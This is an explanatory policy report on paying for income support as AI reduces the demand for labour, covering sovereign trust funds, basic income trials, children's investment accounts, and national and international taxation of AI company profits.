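Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, once had some of the highest incomes in the world from mining phosphate for fertiliser. It put part of the money into a trust to support the population after the phosphate ran out. Around 1990 the trust held more than A$1 billion, or over A$100,000 per person. By 2004 most of the money was gone, and creditors had taken control of the trust's best-known property, an office tower in Melbourne.

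Nauru's governments had grown used to spending heavily without taxing their citizens. When income from phosphate fell, they kept spending and borrowed against the trust. The trust also lost money on hotels and other property, and to fraud. The country backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci, which soon closed. Citizens could do little to stop the losses because the trust published little about its finances.

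A fund of 100 that earns 5% a year after inflation can pay out 5 a year indefinitely. If a government takes 12 a year instead, the fund will be empty in about 11 years. Alaska's constitution makes such withdrawals difficult. In Norway, a parliamentary majority could abandon the spending guideline, so the country depends more on political agreement and on publishing everything the fund owns. Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015 and gave foreign donors a role in supervising it.

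### What people did with cash in trials

Critics of basic income worry that people will stop working if they receive money whether or not they work. The largest American trial of this, by money paid out, was a three-year study by OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman helped to fund. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A lottery selected 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 to receive $50 a month. All were between 21 and 40 and had low or moderate incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent.

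The people who received $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely than the comparison group to be working or looking for work, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents.

Few people gave up work entirely. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment rose in both groups as the economy recovered from the pandemic, from 58 to 72 per cent among recipients and from 59 to 74 per cent in the comparison group.

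Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients mostly used the time for leisure, although supporters of cash payments had hoped they would study or find better jobs. Those who were out of work stayed out 1.1 months longer than the comparison group's average of 7.7 months, but did not end up in better jobs. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, although the researchers could not establish that more of them did. There were also signs that younger recipients pursued more education. The extra leisure benefits recipients, but a national programme would cost more than the payments themselves, because people who work less earn less and pay less tax.

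Most other recent trials have paid less, and several found no effect on work. The table includes three American trials that Vivalt and colleagues summarise, along with a German one.

| Where | Payment | Recipients | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two US states (OpenResearch) | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1,000 people | 1 to 2 fewer hours a week |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month for 2 years | 695 households | Moderate fall in income from other sources |
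| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month for 9 months | 1,067 people | No significant effect |
| Four US cities | $333 a month for 6 years | 400 new mothers | None found |
| Germany | €1,200 a month for 3 years | Just over 100 people living alone | No significant effect |

The differences may come from the size and length of the payments, who received them, or how researchers measured work. Among OpenResearch's participants, the reduction in work appeared larger in official earnings records than in surveys, so trials that rely on surveys may miss part of the effect. The fall in their earnings also grew over the three years. The German trial paid more and found no reduction, but it could easily have missed one as small as OpenResearch's because its sample was small.

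In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is running a much longer trial. It pays adults in some villages about $22.50 a month for 12 years, and paid adults in other villages for two years. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that recipients had not reduced their total work, though many had moved from wage jobs to running small businesses. The result may not carry over to Germany or the United States, which are much richer than these villages.

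### From a trial to a permanent national payment

Someone who knows that the payments will stop after three years has a reason to keep a job that might be hard to get back, which makes a temporary trial understate the effect of a permanent payment on work. The same person might also take time off while the money lasts and return to work later, which makes the trial overstate that effect. Nobody knows which motive is stronger. University of Chicago Urban Labs' *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024) points out that the first papers on OpenResearch's trial also leave out long-term results and any benefits to participants' children.

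A trial with 1,000 people spread across two states is also too small to change wages, rents or prices. If everyone received $1,000 a month, landlords might charge more, and employers might have to pay more for unpleasant jobs. Shops would sell more and might hire more staff. Attitudes to work could change too, since it is easier to stop working when many neighbours have stopped.

Participants in trials don't pay the taxes that a national programme would require. Giving $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US output. Taxes on that scale could affect work and investment more than the payments do.

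Alaska's dividend makes up for some of these weaknesses because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone. In 2018 the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had similar employment before the dividend began. They found that the dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs, but that the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 per cent.

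Jones and Marinescu think some Alaskans chose to work less but others found jobs because people spent their dividends locally. Their evidence, which they call suggestive, is that employment seemed to fall in industries that sell outside the state but not in those that serve local customers. A trial with scattered participants could not detect jobs created by local spending.

But Alaska's dividend is small. Even the record payment in 2022 was little more than a quarter of what OpenResearch's participants received in a year, although a family of four collects four dividends. Oil revenue also funds it, so Alaskans have never paid the taxes a national basic income would require.

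None of this evidence comes from an economy in which AI does most of the work. A national payment that led people to work two hours less a week would be a serious problem today, but it would matter much less if machines could easily do the same work. Under full automation, it would be more important to know what people do with their lives when they have no prospect of a job, and trials cannot show this while most participants can still find one.

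### Accounts for children and workers

In July 2026 the US government began a large programme of personal investment accounts for children under 18, called Trump Accounts. The IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations* (2025) sets out the rules. Children born from 2025 to 2028 can receive $1,000 from the government. Families and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year, while gifts from governments and charities to whole groups of children have no annual limit. The money goes into low-cost funds that track an index of mainly American companies, and nobody can normally withdraw it until the year the child turns 18. From then on, the account follows the rules for ordinary retirement savings, which include a 10 per cent extra tax on many early withdrawals, with exceptions for higher education and a first home.

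In October 2026 the government automatically opened Trump Accounts for about 70 million children, though a parent or guardian must claim an account before the child can use it (Cirrone, *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, 2026). By 1 December the total had passed $9 billion, or about $130 per account (The White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026).

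Fox Business' *'Trump accounts,' explained* reports a Treasury estimate that $1,000 could grow to between $3,000 and $13,800 in 18 years. The lower figure requires a return of 6.3 per cent a year and the higher one 15.7 per cent, which is well above the long-run average for American shares. At a 4 per cent return, a $3,000 account would provide only $120 a year.

The accounts also fail Growiec and colleagues' test for universal basic capital, because people can add to their holdings and cash them in as adults. Suppose two children each receive $1,000 and their accounts earn 6 per cent a year. After 18 years, the child whose family adds nothing will have about $2,900, while the child whose family adds $5,000 every year will have about $157,000. The Economic Policy Institute's *Billionaire-funded Trump Accounts won’t end child poverty* argues that a voluntary savings scheme with a single payment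 of $1,000 is far too small to reduce child poverty much. The Cato Institute objects that the accounts complicate an already fragmented system, and would replace them with simpler savings accounts that receive no direct subsidies.

Wealthy donors have begun to add shares in their own companies to Trump Accounts, which new Treasury rules allow if the gift goes through a charity. Gwynne Shotwell, president of the rocket company SpaceX, pledged 2 million of its shares, worth about $300 million (Lake (2026), *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*). SpaceX and Elon Musk then promised two shares to every active account (Revell (2026), *Trump Accounts explained*), which would be worth about $300 at the price implied by Shotwell's pledge. An Anthropic founder also plans a large gift, according to the Treasury secretary (Reuters (2026), *Anthropic founder to make large gift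 to Trump accounts, Bessent says*). But no child has a right to further gifts, and shares in a single company could lose their value if that company fails.

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposed making the children's accounts permanent and opening them to young adults and to workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. Account holders could withdraw money to retrain or relocate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that the accounts could at the time hold only index funds, not direct stakes in AI companies. The framework would allow the accounts to be funded with shares in those companies, but it leaves open whether the companies would donate the shares or the government would buy them.

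Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon, and would combine them with unemployment insurance and other support. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many workers will probably need long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He suggests a universal basic income paid for by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, and mentions universal capital accounts as another option.

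The accounts would have to become enormous to replace a basic income. At a 4 per cent return, a person needs $300,000 of capital to receive $1,000 a month. Norway's fund holds close to $300,000 for each citizen after three decades of saving. Providing $300,000 for each of the 342 million Americans would take about $103 trillion, nearly 15 times the starting value of the fund in the Sanders bill. Accounts that start with $1,000 could grow that large only if the government kept adding large amounts of capital, or if AI produced returns far above any in the historical record.

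## Contributions and payments across borders

Alaska and Norway pay for their funds with oil from their own territory and spend the money on their own residents. AI income doesn't fit this pattern because the companies that earn it are based in a few countries, while their customers and the workers their products replace live all over the world. Irwin and colleagues point out that most leading AI developers are American or Chinese, and that a handful of rich countries hold most of the advanced chips.

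Suppose a bank in Kenya replaces clerks who cost $10 million a year with an AI service that costs $4 million. The bank's profit rises by $6 million, which Kenya can tax. But Kenya loses the tax on the clerks' wages, and the AI company reports its profit on the $4 million in another country.

Growiec and colleagues allow for this in their model by letting foreigners own part of a country's capital and AI. They note that inequality within the country is the same whether income goes to foreigners or to AI systems that keep what they earn. A country that owns little AI could therefore face the main problem of Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, that income never reaches its own people, while the rest of the world is still in the first stage.

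### A national pool or a worldwide one

The case for a national pool is mostly practical. A government can force companies on its territory to pay, and its citizens can vote it out if it wastes the money. No world government or electorate exists to do the same for a global pool. The host country also supplies the courts, power lines and research that AI companies depend on.

A worldwide pool is arguably fairer than a national one. Developers trained their models on material from people everywhere, and AI will replace workers in countries that have no AI companies to tax. The same amount of money also makes more difference in poor countries. The Sanders fund's $350 billion a year would give each American $1,023, or each person in the world about $43. The $43 would add about 5 per cent to an income of $800 a year, while the $1,023 would add 2 per cent to an income of $50,000.

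A mostly national pool could do as much for the poorest people as one shared equally worldwide. If 10 per cent of the $350 billion went to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, they would receive about $44 each, and the rest would still give every American $921. But a schoolteacher in Brazil would get nothing, which would not satisfy someone who thinks humanity owns the training material in common.

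### How a payer escapes

The easiest way for a company to avoid tax is to move its profits to a country with lower rates. Suppose an AI company's German subsidiary sells services for 100 a year and spends 40 to provide them. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, it owes 18 on its profit of 60. If another subsidiary in a tax haven owns the model and charges the German one 55 a year to use it, the German profit falls to 5 and the tax to 1.5, although the staff, customers and computers have not moved. Tax rules require related companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would pay, but nobody sells the rights to a leading AI model on an open market, so inspectors have little to compare the price with.

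Hardware takes longer to move, but Faivre and Cen warn that taxes on electricity or water could push computing offshore. A company can put a foreign parent at the top of the group to escape rules that depend on where the parent is based, though US law makes this difficult if the old shareholders still own most of the company. Owners can also move abroad.

Countries encourage all this by undercutting one another's tax rates. Suppose countries A and B each have companies that can't leave, with total profits of 100. Other companies, with another 100 in total, go wherever the rate is lower and split evenly if the rates are equal. Voters in both countries will accept a rate of up to 30 per cent.

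| Rate in A | Rate in B | A collects | B collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 45 | 45 |
| 25% | 30% | 50 | 30 |
| 25% | 20% | 25 | 40 |
| 15% | 20% | 30 | 20 |

Each cut makes sense for the country that makes it, but the two countries' combined revenue falls from 90 to 50. B then does best by returning to 30 per cent and collecting 30 from the companies that can't leave. A can then raise its rate to just below 30 per cent, and the cuts start again. An agreed minimum of 25 per cent would stop the cuts early. Each country would then collect 37.5, which is less than it began with but more than it could get by returning to 30 per cent.

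With real companies, the effects spread well beyond two countries. Speck (2026) reports in *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms* that Dyrda and colleagues used the 2017 US tax reform to study how multinationals carry the effects of one country's tax changes to others.

### California's billionaires

California nearly tested whether very rich people leave to avoid a tax. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-off 5 per cent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. It would have applied to those living in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so leaving after that date would not have avoided the tax. But a trade union filed the proposal in October 2025, so billionaires had more than two months to leave before the deadline. Google's co-founder Larry Page began cutting his ties with the state in 2025 and could have avoided nearly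 $15 billion in tax, according to Lake (2026), in *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*.

Voters rejected the tax in November 2026 by 52.8 to 47.2 per cent (Hwang, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, 2026). The union plans to try again in 2028, but Proposition 42, which voters also narrowly approved, will make that harder. It bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, and only another ballot measure can undo it (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). On the same day, Californians extended a higher tax on large incomes, so they were not against taxing the rich in general.

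The tax never took effect, so the evidence concerns how people responded to the threat of it. Jaros and Rauh (2026), in *The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act*, found that publicly confirmed departures had removed 28.6 per cent of the wealth the tax would have covered. They expected the tax to raise about $30 billion but to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off overall, because of the income tax lost from people who left. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *California Billionaires*, expected it to raise about $100 billion, with only minor losses of income tax. Saez had been an unpaid adviser on the tax's design.

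Part of the dispute is about who had really left California. Seven people account for roughly $540 billion of the wealth that moved (Lin, 2026, *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall into a...*), so a few residency rulings could have shifted the revenue by many billions. Economists who helped design the tax think that some of the seven, including Google co-founder Sergey Brin, were probably still California taxpayers on the date that determined who owed it.

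Whether the state gains or loses overall depends more on how long the losses last. Suppose the state loses $2 billion a year in income tax, and discounts future losses at 3 per cent after allowing for growth. Losses that continue forever are worth $67 billion today, far more than the $30 billion raised, while losses that end after ten years are worth $17 billion, which leaves the state ahead. Boll and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent to treat the tax as a single event and the departures as permanent, because some people may return and new fortunes will appear. Their objection is fair if billionaires believe that the tax will never come back, but the union's promise to try again gives billionaires reason to doubt that.

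The episode shows that a few very rich people can remove a large part of a tax base at short notice. It is weaker evidence about national taxes. An American can avoid California's taxes by moving to Florida, but the US federal government taxes its citizens wherever they live.

### The global minimum tax

Under a plan that more than 130 countries backed in 2021, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. If a tax haven charges less, it can collect the difference through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it, and if that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

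In the German example, the company would owe 8.25 on the 55 it had moved to the haven, bringing its total tax to 9.75. Shifting profits would save it 8.25 instead of 16.5. The rules also exempt a small return on buildings and equipment, so countries can still compete for data centres.

American companies are now partly exempt from the minimum tax. The G7 group of large rich economies agreed to the exemption in June 2025, and the wider group of countries behind the tax adopted it in January 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). American companies still owe any domestic top-up tax that a tax haven charges, but other countries can no longer collect what the haven leaves untaxed, as the accountancy firm EY (2026) explains.

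The justification for the exemption is that the United States has its own minimum tax, but that tax averages foreign profits across countries. A company that pays 28 per cent on 100 of profit in one country and nothing on 100 in another has an average rate of 14 per cent, which is about enough to satisfy the American rule. The exemption matters a great deal for AI because many of the leading companies are American.

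The minimum tax also does little to direct money to where customers and displaced workers live. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large windfalls from it. In the example, the havens collect the 8.25, and Germany gets nothing extra unless the company decides that shifting profits is no longer worthwhile. Speck asks whether countries will now compete through regulation and tax incentives instead.

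### Giving customers' countries a right to tax

A second part of the 2021 plan would have moved some taxing rights to the countries where customers live. It would have covered groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10 per cent, and reallocated a quarter of the profit above that margin. A company with revenue of $100 billion and profit of $30 billion has $20 billion above the margin, so its customers' countries could have taxed $5 billion of its profit. A country with 2 per cent of the sales could have taxed $100 million of that profit.

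Negotiators published a treaty text in 2023 but never opened it for signature. The treaty could not take effect without the United States, where many of the companies have their headquarters. President Trump disowned the OECD tax deal in January 2025. The participating countries have asked the OECD to plan further work on taxing the digital economy, according to Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*.

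Some governments have already introduced digital services taxes on their own. Britain takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, and France has a similar tax at 3 per cent. These taxes are easy to calculate, but they have angered trade partners. Canada dropped its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

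The United Nations is negotiating a broader tax convention, with separate protocols on cross-border services and tax disputes. The sixth of nine negotiating sessions opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026, and the final texts are due in September 2027 (Bajpai, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, 2026). The July draft would let a customer's country tax payments for automated digital services but leaves the rates open (EY, *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026). A May draft included cloud computing (The Next Web, *UN draft protocol would expand nations’ right to tax tech giants*).

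Countries disagree about whether to tax the whole of a cross-border payment or only the profit in it. A 10 per cent tax on payments of 100 is 10, which is a sixth of the profit for a company that makes a profit of 60 but twice the profit for one that makes 5. Many OECD countries find a tax on the whole payment unacceptable. But delegates generally agreed that the draft's method for taxing only the profit was inadequate, according to IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026).

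Older treaties could be a bigger obstacle. More than 80 per cent of cross-border trade in services takes place between countries that already have a bilateral tax treaty, and ICTD warns that the protocol would have little overall effect if it applied only to the rest. The draft of the main convention discussed in Nairobi also does not require countries to end harmful tax practices or refrain from new ones, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a campaign group's running account of the talks. The United States walked out of the negotiations in February 2025, so countries using any new right to tax American AI companies would have to withstand American retaliation.

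### Contributions that follow the sale

Garman has proposed a fund that companies would pay into according to where they make their sales. Irwin and colleagues would likewise collect their token tax in the customer's country. A company can move its patents to Bermuda and its head office to Singapore, but its French customers stay in France, so it can escape a French charge on those sales only if it stops selling there.

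The EU has shown that taxing purchases from foreign companies can work. Since 2003 it has required sellers from outside the bloc to charge value-added tax on digital services sold to European consumers. Enforcement is harder when the buyer is a multinational, because it can sign the contract through a subsidiary in a country without such a tax.

A charge on sales may be hard to escape but fall on local customers instead of the foreign owners it is meant to reach. If a country puts 10 per cent on a $20 chatbot subscription and the company raises its price to $22, customers pay the whole charge and the owners lose only the sales that the higher price discourages. To reach the owners' rent, the country could instead tax a share of the company's worldwide profit equal to the country's share of the company's sales. A country with 3 per cent of sales would tax $30 million of a $1 billion worldwide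 profit, wherever the company reported that profit.

Sales also don't always happen where people lose their jobs. Suppose an American retailer closes a call centre in Manila and buys an AI service to answer its calls. The Philippines loses the wages and, because the buyer is in the United States, has no sale to tax. Under Irwin and colleagues' exemption for business use, nobody would owe any token tax. A common fund could solve this by collecting money where sales occur and paying it out by population or need, but the countries with the most sales would have to give up that money.

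### Voluntary funds

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a Global Fund for AI in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Governments and companies would contribute money, computing power or other resources, and the fund would help countries that lack computing, data and testing tools get access to them. The fund would help people build and use AI, but it would not replace lost wages.

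Later that year, UN members asked the secretary-general, António Guterres, to develop voluntary ways of paying for such help. In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, he set a target of $3 billion for a global fund. That is about 37 cents for each person in the world, or enough to rent roughly 125,000 H100 chips for a year at the October price. Nvidia takes in that much revenue in less than three days. No country or company is obliged to contribute to the fund.

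Other pools have started with firmer commitments. Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest, launched in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, charities and companies, and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Switzerland helped set up the International Computation and AI Network in 2024 to give researchers in poorer countries time on European supercomputers. Both support particular projects rather than paying households.

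*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money that AI earns. A country that receives chips can develop its own systems, including dangerous ones, while one that receives access to a model depends on a supplier that can switch it off. Sharing money poses less of either risk, but it is the hardest option to get a donor country's voters to accept.

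### Why a leading country might pay

One reason for a leading country to share its gains from AI with other countries is security. A country that expects a share has less reason to steal models, join a rival or ignore safety rules, and the leading country may need others to help track chips. It may also want customers, since people who lose their wages stop buying its exports. Influence is another motive. In July 2025, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, and the Trump administration announced a programme to export American chips and models to allies. Both offers spread the giver's technology and standards, which a payment into a neutral fund would not do.

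These motives favour gifts to chosen partners over contributions to a common pool. Suppose a $10 billion fund would prevent unrest that would cost the United States and China $8 billion each. Neither would pay for the fund alone. Both would gain by splitting the bill, but each would be tempted to free ride. Foreign aid is a discouraging precedent. Rich countries have had a target of 0.7 per cent of national income since 1970, but in 2024 the main donors gave an average of 0.33 per cent.

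A leading country may also fear that sharing will help a military rival, or that its own displaced workers will resent payments abroad. Its commercial motive for sharing could fade just as other countries' need grew. Under full automation, a country with enough machines, energy and minerals could produce nearly everything itself, and would have little use for foreign customers who had nothing to sell in return.
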